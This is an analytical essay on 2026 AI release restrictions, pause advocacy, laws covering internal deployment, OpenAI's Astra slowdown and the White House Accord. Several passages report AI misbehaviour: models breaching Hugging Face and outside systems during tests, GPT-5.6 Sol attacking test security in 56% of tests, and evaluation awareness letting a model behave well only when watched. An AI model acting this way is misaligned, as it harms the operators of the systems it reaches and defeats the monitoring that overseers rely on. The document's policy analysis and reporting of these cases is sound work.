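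Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn of American progress by spying. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since it kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The argument is weaker for other American companies, which lack a state's intelligence services and could learn a lot from a rival's published results.

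### Benefits of a delay

A delay can temporarily reduce misuse by giving defenders a head start. The best evidence for this in 2026 is Project Glasswing, whose partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. If Anthropic had released the model without restrictions in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before they were fixed.

The June post nevertheless argues that Mythos should have been released soon after training. The main reason it gives is that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That standard gives little weight to ordinary cyberattacks. A hospital or power company that could lose its systems for a week has good reason to use a different one, and much of the disagreement over Mythos is about which standard to apply.

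The post also overstates the delay for most purposes. It counts four months from 24 February, when Anthropic began using Mythos internally. But Fable 5, a comparable model, reached the public 15 weeks later and went offline again only because of the government's directive.

For later models, the author expects a delay to help against misuse in the short term, have unclear effects over the following one to five years, and probably do harm in the long run. Regular releases show people what models can be used for and let more defenders prepare. A sudden release after a long delay makes everyone adapt to a bigger jump in capability. The author thinks a permanently wide gap, in which defenders always have a much better model than the public, might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term. But companies would have to give up a lot of revenue to maintain this gap, and one release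 that broke the pattern could catch the public unprepared.

Defending against a biological weapon is probably harder than defending against a cyberattack, which strengthens the case for keeping dangerous biological help from the public. But a developer can often do this by making the released model refuse such requests, with little effect on defenders. Refusals work less well in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need to find the same flaws. Restricting access for a few months may protect against cyberattacks better than refusals do.

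The head start helps only the defenders whom the developer chooses. Hugging Face was investigating the breach with open-source models when OpenAI got in touch, and OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme only afterwards. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for broad access for defenders everywhere. He has an interest in openness because his company's business is sharing AI models, but the example is fair, since nobody listing critical defenders had included Hugging Face before the breach.

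### Slower rivals and later limits

The June post describes faster AI research as perhaps the biggest disadvantage of public release. Research use and distillation by rivals bring dangerous capabilities closer and reduce the top developer's lead. The author still thinks the benefits of release are larger, and hopes that developers can block the use of public models for frontier research, as Anthropic has tried to do with Fable 5.

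A larger lead might also make the leader more careful. Anthropic's promise to delay highly capable models depends partly on having a clear lead, so anything that slows its rivals makes the promise more likely to apply. But a larger lead also gives one company more power, and the company could use that lead to build a stronger model instead. The benefit depends on the leader committing to slow down development as well as delay release.

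The author also considers it quite possible that delaying release could be a first step towards limits on internal deployment or on development itself, and asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. A government that learns to test models and judge their risks could go on to use those skills earlier in a model's life. It could equally conclude that it has dealt with the problem. The author does not say how to tell in advance which will happen.

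### Laws that reach internal deployment

The post lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the measures that could delay public release. The most detailed duties in all three apply to release. Both state laws also cover internal use, and the EU law may too, but the post does not mention this.

California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they make a new frontier model available to others. Kwon and Casper explain that large developers must also describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. These developers must review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when ordinary development becomes use that the law covers.

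The post also says that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish the transparency report. In New York, every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical transparency reports. A company can publish its report on the day of release, so the requirement involves no waiting period and should cause much less delay than the federal restrictions of 2026 did.

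Pistillo writes that it is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts "into service" in the EU, including for its own use. A system is a model together with the software and permissions that let it act. For general-purpose models on their own, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, which seems to exclude internal models. But recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Because a model needs tools and permissions to do AI research, Pistillo thinks most internal research models could fall under the Act.

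A company would have several replies. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act separately exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled laboratory work from product development. Training a small model with a deliberate fault to study it would probably be exempt, but using a model to improve the company's next product probably would not. Because the Act covers systems that staff use in the EU or whose output people use there, a company that kept both the model and its output in its American offices would have a stronger case for being outside the law.

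For models that the Act does cover, some duties begin well before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply, signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and may continue developing or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. On paper, this limits development and internal use more than either state law does, although each developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

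| Duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report at release | Detailed report on the model's risks and capabilities | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Regular information on internal use | High-level safety framework, if the Act applies | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter |
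| Reports of serious incidents | Throughout the model's life | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will also require large developers to register with the state, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require.

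The quarterly summaries give regulators, but not the public, some information about internal use. Legislators removed California's internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Legislature analysis. Regulators get the company's summary without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for them to verify it. The summaries can also go out of date quickly. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools every day in February. By March its capabilities may be very different, but if the company considers each change too small to require disclosure, it reports nothing until the next summary. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

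Anthropic's own policy requires more public disclosure than the state laws do. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of those risks within 30 days. It published its discussion of Mythos on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* finds it unclear whether this broke the policy, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that. The author recommends that Anthropic make the determination before it deploys a model internally. The author also concludes that Anthropic probably broke a different rule, because some outside partners had used Mythos for weeks before Anthropic published anything.

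Liability law might apply to internal deployment even without mentioning it. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that making developers pay for serious harm would delay public release but not affect internal use, which it assumes causes no direct harm. The Hugging Face breach contradicted that assumption within weeks. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the breach, and other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents, Axios reported. A developer that had to pay for such damage would have a financial reason to secure its internal tests, even if it didn't plan to release the model.

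## How advocates and critics judged the 2026 release restrictions

Few people defended the way the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Pause advocates wanted the government to limit development, which it had not done. Several commentators who worry about the same dangers objected more to the procedure, in which officials decided case by case and mostly in secret. Opponents of regulation blamed the restrictions on the people who had warned about AI.

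### Pause advocates

In April, before the government had restricted anything, PauseAI gave its view on withholding models. In *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, written in the week Mythos Preview was announced, the group accepted that a large-scale disaster might not be imminent while the model was withheld from the public. It was more worried that Anthropic would use Mythos to build a successor, which would arrive sooner as a result and might inherit its faults. PauseAI's most important demand was therefore to pause development of the next generation, not just to regulate deployment.

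PauseAI called Project Glasswing "damage control for a crisis they manufactured". It expected that many embedded devices and old industrial systems would never get a patch, however long a head start defenders had. One reader replied that a competitor would have built a model with the same abilities a few months later anyway, so giving Mythos to defenders first could prevent a lot of damage. The reader added that training Mythos might still have been irresponsible. The reply therefore addresses much of PauseAI's criticism of Glasswing, but not its criticism of Anthropic's decision to build the model.

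PauseAI also published an article on the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The blogger akmaier, in *What Really Needs a Pause*, complained that the group treated the restriction as a victory for safety and a reason for more pausing, while ignoring the benefits people lose when they can't use a strong model. That is an opponent's summary and may exaggerate PauseAI's enthusiasm. The directive achieved very little by the group's own standard, because the public statement PauseAI asks people to sign calls for a pause on training, which the directive did not restrict. SBS News' *PauseAI concerned about controversial new AI tool*, an interview about Mythos with PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, also says the group wants to halt development itself. In 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its statement because some people thought it implied a short pause.

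Readers raised the "Fable ban" as an objection to PauseAI's strategy. The group says politicians will act only under pressure from organised voters, yet the White House had acted without it. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without such pressure. But he thought the ban reflected the interests of a few powerful actors, and that a lasting international pause would go against those interests. He also thought that if an executive imposed a measure overnight without public backing, another could reverse it just as quickly.

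The government lifted the ban after 18 days. It is unclear whether organised voters would have kept it in place. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 before the directive, and many of them presumably wanted it back. Even people who fear superintelligence may dislike losing a product they use at work.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, agreed with PauseAI about the main danger. He wrote in Common Dreams that "AI hacking isn't the scariest thing about Mythos Preview" and that Anthropic's plan to use it to build further models was much more dangerous. He called for an indefinite global pause on creating more powerful systems. Earlier in 2026, Krueger and his colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, nonprofits and universities. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent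 risks, and 17 expected companies to reserve models capable of it for internal use. The group is too small to represent the whole field, but if the 17 are right, a rule on release would not apply to the models that worry Krueger most.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more welcoming, since it wants government review of releases as well as limits on development. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing before release. In a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the premise "enormously encouraging". He wanted a review "with real teeth" and argued that no single company should be free to release a system that could undermine national security. FLI noted that the only reason Mythos had not wreaked havoc was that Anthropic had chosen to hold it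 back.

Aguirre was still positive after President Trump signed the executive order in June. According to the Future of Life Institute, he called it "an important step in the right direction" but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough. Both of his statements came before the directive on Fable 5, so he was judging a plan for review, not how officials later behaved. He had compared the plan with oversight of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The nuclear comparison supports a stronger demand, because nuclear regulators also license and inspect reactors during construction.

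FLI has funded PauseAI, so the two groups are not fully independent. They reacted differently to the restrictions mainly because FLI counts protection against misuse as progress in itself.

### Approval by the White House

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Zvi Mowshowitz, the harshest critic of this procedure, called it "rather maximally terrible" because the White House could now decide who gets a frontier model for any reason and without explanation. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond compared the procedure to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies one at a time.

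Mowshowitz expected officials to favour Americans and to treat Anthropic with more suspicion than OpenAI, and he worried they might use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. He also doubted that they knew what they meant by "Mythos-like" capability. A weaker model may reproduce one of Mythos's findings without being able to do everything Mythos can. Officials who treated such a model as Mythos-like might restrict the wrong models, or demand that companies prevent every jailbreak, which nobody knows how to do.

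He did not object to government involvement as such. He was glad that the government had begun to act and that the policy covered more than one company. The delay didn't bother him much either, as long as it stayed short.

The events of that summer partly support his view. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* describes how the Fable directive came about. After hearing of the jailbreak from Amazon, officials telephoned Dario Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. They later complained that he had not taken the matter seriously enough. A company's access to its own market should not depend on how a phone call goes. The government then also kept its formal review framework secret. But officials did not insist on the impossible. They accepted Anthropic's new filter, and OpenAI was able to release GPT-5.6 to the public within two weeks.

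Critics with different politics also objected to the amount of discretion. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics sceptical of regulation, had already criticised the executive order in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Advocates of market-led development were happy that the review was voluntary and shorter than first proposed, but the group warned against letting a government's national security agencies review information technology in advance. It thought the real risk was the militarisation of AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *Who should control AI* asks how comfortable people should be when one company or government can veto a technology that tens or hundreds of millions of people use.

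Some pause advocates want to bring decisions about AI under public control. The June restrictions moved some decisions from company executives to White House officials. Those officials work for an elected president, but they published neither their criteria nor their reasons, so voters had little basis for judging them.

Akmaier objected to restricting access by nationality, arguing that nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is trustworthy and that a rule should instead consider how people behave, what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that Europe and Taiwan would have very different incentives if only Americans could use the best models. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a treaty that relied on tracking chips would need its help. A restriction that alienates such countries could make an international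 pause harder to negotiate.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the reversals more than the restriction. Published two days after the government lifted the controls, it calls the administration's approach volatile and says this undercuts global safety and governance at a pivotal time. Companies have much less reason to invest in meeting a standard that may disappear within three weeks than in preparing for a strict rule they know will last.

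### Who was to blame

Opponents of regulation told safety advocates that the restrictions were what they had asked for. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Mowshowitz "you got what you wanted", then deleted the post. Matjaž Leonardis argued more carefully that advocates had spent months making government control of AI seem legitimate, and asked why they opposed it now that the government had taken control.

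SE Gyges (2026) made the most detailed case against Anthropic in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, arguing that the company had directly asked for the directive. As evidence, he quoted an essay in which Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates Amodei's call for mandatory testing to two days before the directive.

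Gyges is right that Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a deployment, but Amodei had attached conditions. A qualified third party would test the model first, and the government could use its power only against four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The directive instead followed a report from one of Anthropic's backers, gave no details of the concern, and restricted people by nationality. Nothing in Amodei's proposal called for locking foreign staff out of their own company's models.

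Mowshowitz replied to the broader charge with an analogy to Covid-19. In January 2020 some people warned that the virus would spread and urged the government to prepare. It did little, then improvised lockdowns in March. He argued that it would be absurd to blame the lockdowns on the people who had given the warning, or to tell them to be happy about the result, because they had not asked for lockdowns.

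He also turned the accusation back on opponents of regulation. Legislators had considered rules with safeguards against government abuse, such as SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Opponents fought these proposals and insisted that no preparation was necessary. When officials became alarmed by what models could do to computer security, they had no tested procedure and made one up.

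The parable's logic holds, since a warning is not an endorsement of every response to it, but it is less convincing about foresight. Mowshowitz accepts that governments rarely adopt the version of a policy that its supporters want, and people who call for state action should allow for that. His account of what better laws would have done is also open to doubt. SB 1047 was a state bill and could not have removed the White House's export-control powers, though it might have given officials more information and practice, which could have made them less likely to panic.

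Gyges raised a fairer objection, that Mowshowitz had defended the executive order only three weeks earlier. Mowshowitz agreed that the question was reasonable. He had supported the order because he thought the alternative was no policy at all, but he had warned then that it gave the executive branch almost unlimited leverage and had wanted Congress to replace it with a proper law as soon as possible. He thought the White House would have restricted GPT-5.6 even without the order, because the review procedure the order called for did not yet exist and OpenAI had already agreed to cooperate.

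### What officials might learn from testing

The blogger longerramblings was more hopeful in *Fables - Pt II*, written just after Fable 5 returned, but accepted most of the criticisms. Outside researchers would find it harder to study the newest models, and the government would gain too much power over who could use them. Companies might also develop models in secret, since officials would see only those planned for release. Even so, longerramblings could not see why the policy was "maximally" terrible.

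The argument for optimism is that testing would give officials direct experience of frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6. Staff at security agencies are used to responding to serious threats, and some might realise that the danger extends well beyond hacking. The request to OpenAI also suggested that the administration was worried about a general level of capability and had not simply singled out Anthropic. A government that understood the problem might later replace its bad policies with better ones.

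Officials could learn this only if they looked for it. The executive order asked agencies to develop tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such tests can show a lot about what a malicious user could do, but much less about whether a model might pursue goals of its own. longerramblings recognises this problem and warns that the government could spend years chasing individual jailbreaks while missing companies' internal use of AI to build stronger AI.

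*The current bottleneck is political will* similarly argues that Fable 5 briefly drew attention, but policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. Its author runs a think tank that tries to change policymakers' minds, and acknowledges that this could be seen as either a conflict of interest or two years of experience. On this view, testing alone would not be enough, and someone would have to explain to officials what they were missing.

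Even the lesson about misuse may have been too narrow. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), saw Fable as another incremental improvement. He assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. An official who concludes that Fable is uniquely dangerous will be unprepared when several other companies have similar models.

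The Hugging Face breach in July was probably a better lesson in misalignment than any planned test, because OpenAI's models did something no user had asked for. It fits the optimists' view that officials who pay attention will eventually recognize risks beyond cybersecurity. But officials did not need a release restriction to learn from the breach, since it happened in one of OpenAI's own tests.

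Both longerramblings and Mowshowitz also saw an opportunity for diplomacy. The US government had shown that it would make real sacrifices for security, and Mowshowitz wanted it to use this to begin talks with other countries. Such sacrifices are convincing when a government keeps making them, though, and this government stopped within three weeks. The directive also barred foreigners from two very strong models while US companies went on developing the next ones. To other countries, that could look at least as much like an attempt to keep an advantage as an offer of mutual restraint.

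### First step or substitute

While the government's controls were still in force, a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that people might later see the period as a pause, at least in deployment. The commenter opposed pauses and expected this one to produce nothing useful for AI safety. They predicted that advocates would then demand access to the companies, then a halt to development, and finally a permanent halt. Another user replied that a deployment pause would be roughly neutral for safety, slightly weakening the incentive to develop models but greatly reducing outside scrutiny of the systems inside companies.

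The commenter was too pessimistic about the useful work. Within weeks Anthropic had built its new filter, and government researchers had tested it. Anthropic had also agreed to let outside security researchers report weaknesses through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws. All of this concerned misuse, so it would not reassure anyone who mainly fears misalignment. The reply was more accurate, but it left out the fact that independent researchers lost access while government testers gained it.

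Some supporters of a pause hope for the sequence that the commenter feared. A government that reviews releases has to hire experts, design tests and build working relationships with the companies, and it would need the same things to regulate development. Mowshowitz also thought the restrictions had ended a period in which serious federal action on AI seemed politically impossible. FLI's Aguirre treated the executive order as a first step and encouraged the president to go further. The AI Futures Project also considers this path possible, but it opposes release delays unless development slows too.

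Fournes's point about incentives is the best reason to doubt that release restrictions will lead to limits on development. A release restriction can suit a government that wants to stay ahead. It keeps a strong model away from foreign rivals and criminals, while American companies keep developing and American agencies get early access. A limit on development would require that government to give up some of its advantage. Officials could become very good at controlling releases and still not want to limit development.

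Companies have a similar reason to prefer release rules, which let them keep their best models for their own research. If they can present those rules as an answer to public concern, pressure for stronger measures may fade. Commenters on da Rui and Fournes's article discussed this danger. One relayed an argument that industry tends to capture the political will behind a movement, so that regulation ends up protecting the largest companies. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, a US railway regulator.

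Other commenters answered that capture threatens any attempt at regulation, including quiet lobbying. To justify giving up, one would have to show that captured regulation is worse than unrestricted competition. One commenter thought captured regulation might even be better, because there would be less of a race. The capture argument is therefore more useful as a warning about how to campaign than as a reason not to campaign.

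PauseAI tries to guard against substitutes by organising around a single, clear demand and teaching its members to expect claims that the industry is already meeting it. In June the word "pause" proved less clear than the group needs. Albergotti had applied it to the Fable directive, and the LessWrong commenter had applied it to a halt that let training continue. Advocates who want to avoid a substitute would do better to name the step they want restricted, as PauseAI's statement does by specifying training.

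The restrictions can be judged partly by whether later rules apply earlier in a model's development. In August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which suggests that the executive branch, at least, was not moving toward limits on development. But the AI company employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* a week earlier wanted more than release restrictions. They asked for tools to pace automated research, and described this request as building on work to monitor releases.

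### Slowing development by accident

Release restrictions might also slow development unintentionally. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, has argued that badly designed rules often do. If she is right, pause advocates have some reason to tolerate restrictions they consider badly designed.

The 2026 restrictions give her view limited support. The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the clumsiest, but it accidentally did more to slow development than the better-designed request on GPT-5.6. The directive interfered most directly with research because it locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, while the request was aimed more precisely at customers and let OpenAI's researchers carry on.

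The same case shows why advocates shouldn't rely on such accidents. A badly designed rule quickly provokes opposition, and the government withdrew this one before it could have had much effect. The rule applied to only one company, so a longer restriction might have given a competitor the lead instead of slowing everyone. It also didn't distinguish between employees making models more capable and those making them safer, so advocates who want a slowdown to gain time for safety research would have lost some of that research.

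Release rules are also less likely than many other rules to slow development by accident, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A drug company can't do that with an unapproved drug. A badly designed release rule slows development only if it also takes away something research depends on, such as staff, chips or money.

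## Steps after July 2026 towards limits on development

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its frontier training, which none of that year's release restrictions had required. In September the head of Anthropic called for all the leading companies to slow down together. President Trump refused, and six companies instead signed an accord that commits them to monitoring training but not to limiting it.

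### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its explicit commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The trigger for that pause depended only on Anthropic's own models and protections, but the company's firm promise to delay a model now also depends on its rivals.

Anthropic justified the change by writing that stopping alone could result in "a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. This reasoning is more convincing for a long pause than a short one. A company that is months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be ahead, so the danger of losing the lead to a careless competitor is not a good reason to drop every unconditional commitment.

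Anthropic's old policy would have required it to stop if it found its own protections inadequate, but it may now carry on if its rivals do. This change made no visible difference that summer. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff mistakenly left them connected to the internet. On 14 August the company nevertheless maintained that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page safety report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It could have reached the same conclusion under the old policy, since it had always judged its own protections.

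### OpenAI's slowdown of Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, still had a trigger that did not depend on rivals. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also counts if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra met this definition. OpenAI acted on that doubt before it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

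Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described a pause in "frontier training efforts". OpenAI's own account, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and its update of 1 September, is narrower and describes several separate restrictions.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach in July | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly", and other work case by case |
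| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | The same breach | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra's possible Critical rating | From 7 August, with a significant number of workloads still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra | OpenAI wanted better security and more evidence of alignment | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
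| Some smaller experimental runs | Not specified | Still on hold on 1 September |

The two-week pause was therefore a response to an accident that did not involve Astra. The restrictions of 7 August followed more directly from the Preparedness Framework, and they allowed any Astra work that met the new security requirements to continue. None of the three statements mentions a halt to pretraining, and smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was on hold.

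OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that on 18 August OpenAI executives gave no estimate of how long the delays would last, and that Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment there, said the company was still far from normal. OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later. It released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that Business and Pro customers began getting it a day later. That was four weeks after the 7 August announcement, but the delay may have been shorter or longer, because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date.

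To show that Astra was safe enough to release, OpenAI cited tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach. Testers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a shortcut, which was to attack the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried it. In another test, an automated reviewer rejected an action Astra proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

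These are large improvements, but six days after the release OpenAI expanded the discussion of the tests' limits in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also advised readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave well only when it recognises a test.

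The most lasting change may be OpenAI's new monitoring of its own research, which covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Automated detectors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. These teams are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff had seen an alert and decided that the test could continue.

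This rule applies to training and can stop it, which no government measure of 2026 did. It also requires monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the compute used to run a model rather than train it). But each stop lasts only as long as the teams think necessary, and OpenAI can change the rule at any time.

The slowdown served one of the pause advocates' aims fairly well, by gaining time for safety work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first, and it put more monitoring and alignment training in place before restarting the large run. The slowdown did much less to stop capabilities from growing. In the week after 7 August, researchers moved most of the chips they could no longer use for Astra to other projects. The public gained no say either, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed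 the administration voluntarily.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. She thinks pacing should mean that companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. That resembles PauseAI's condition for resuming training, though PauseAI sets a much higher standard and wants an international agency to apply it.

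Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Staff can therefore put some pressure on a company to slow down, but investors may push the other way. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI.

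### Amodei's call for a joint slowdown

On 12 September Amodei went further than Anthropic had in June, when it wanted only the option to slow down later. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Amodei's essay, in which he warned that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together to concentrate on safety.

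Amodei did not think voluntary action by one company would be enough. He called for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards were good enough for the models Anthropic had in August but might not be for those it expected within a year.

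Of the steps after July, this proposal came closest to what pause advocates want because it concerned development itself. A joint slowdown could gain time for safety research and ease the race. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. But agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier than agreeing on a pace, how to check it and when to speed up again. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had asked the government to help build the tools for settling these questions.

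### The administration's refusal

Trump rejected the idea within days. He said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. He called the companies' concerns a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, has also dismissed the risks as overblown.

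Trump's argument about China is strongest against a slowdown by American companies alone. Amodei also wanted negotiations with China, and if China agreed to slow down and others could verify that it had, the American lead would not have to shrink. Trump could reply that such an agreement might never come. The disagreement would then be about whether to seek one, and whether American companies should slow down in the meantime.

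David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. Trump made almost the opposite complaint, asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might ruin small companies and protect large ones, but they would be unlikely to both bankrupt Anthropic and secure its lead.

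Sacks was more persuasive when he argued that companies frightened by their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI had shown in August that a company can do this for a few weeks. But Amodei was asking for a longer slowdown, and a company that slows down alone for a year could lose its lead to one that doesn't. Sacks also pointed out that companies could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as evidence that their motives were not purely altruistic, but that risk also gives them a reason to mean what they say about slowing down.

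The refusal left Amodei without the help of the government he most needed. No one else could require American companies to slow down together, and negotiations with China would have to start without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could in principle have acted without waiting for the White House to change its position. In mid-September, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, Garekar found that congressional leaders said something should be done but had no firm plans. Some proposals addressed catastrophic risks such as biological or nuclear threats, and others would ban superintelligence. Later that month, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar presented a bill that would also ban it.

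On 29 September, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Under Trump's June executive order, companies choose whether to submit a model for review, so mandatory reviews would have given the public more control, at least through its elected government. They would have limited development only if they applied before or during training and let reviewers stop the work.

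The same distinction matters for the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A power to shut down a running model would protect people from that model, but it would not necessarily prevent a company from training the next one. Garekar writes that the White House has already proved it has a "kill switch", referring to the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those controls left Anthropic free to train new models. To serve pause advocates' main aim, a switch would have to stop training runs, with a clear rule for when to use it and when training may resume.

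### The White House Accord

On the day the Senate bill failed, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. The Accord concerns frontier models in general, not just the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

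*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the Accord's contents. The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table lists the clauses and dates.

| Clause | What companies should do | Deadline | Limit on training or internal deployment |
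|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | No threshold at which either must stop |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | None |
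| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work | None |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams, receive their reports and the auditors', and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | None, though a board could choose to order a stop |
| Shared standards | Meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices | None | None unless the companies agree on one |
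| Future law | Keep the commitments whether or not they become law, which the Accord says may eventually make sense | None | None |

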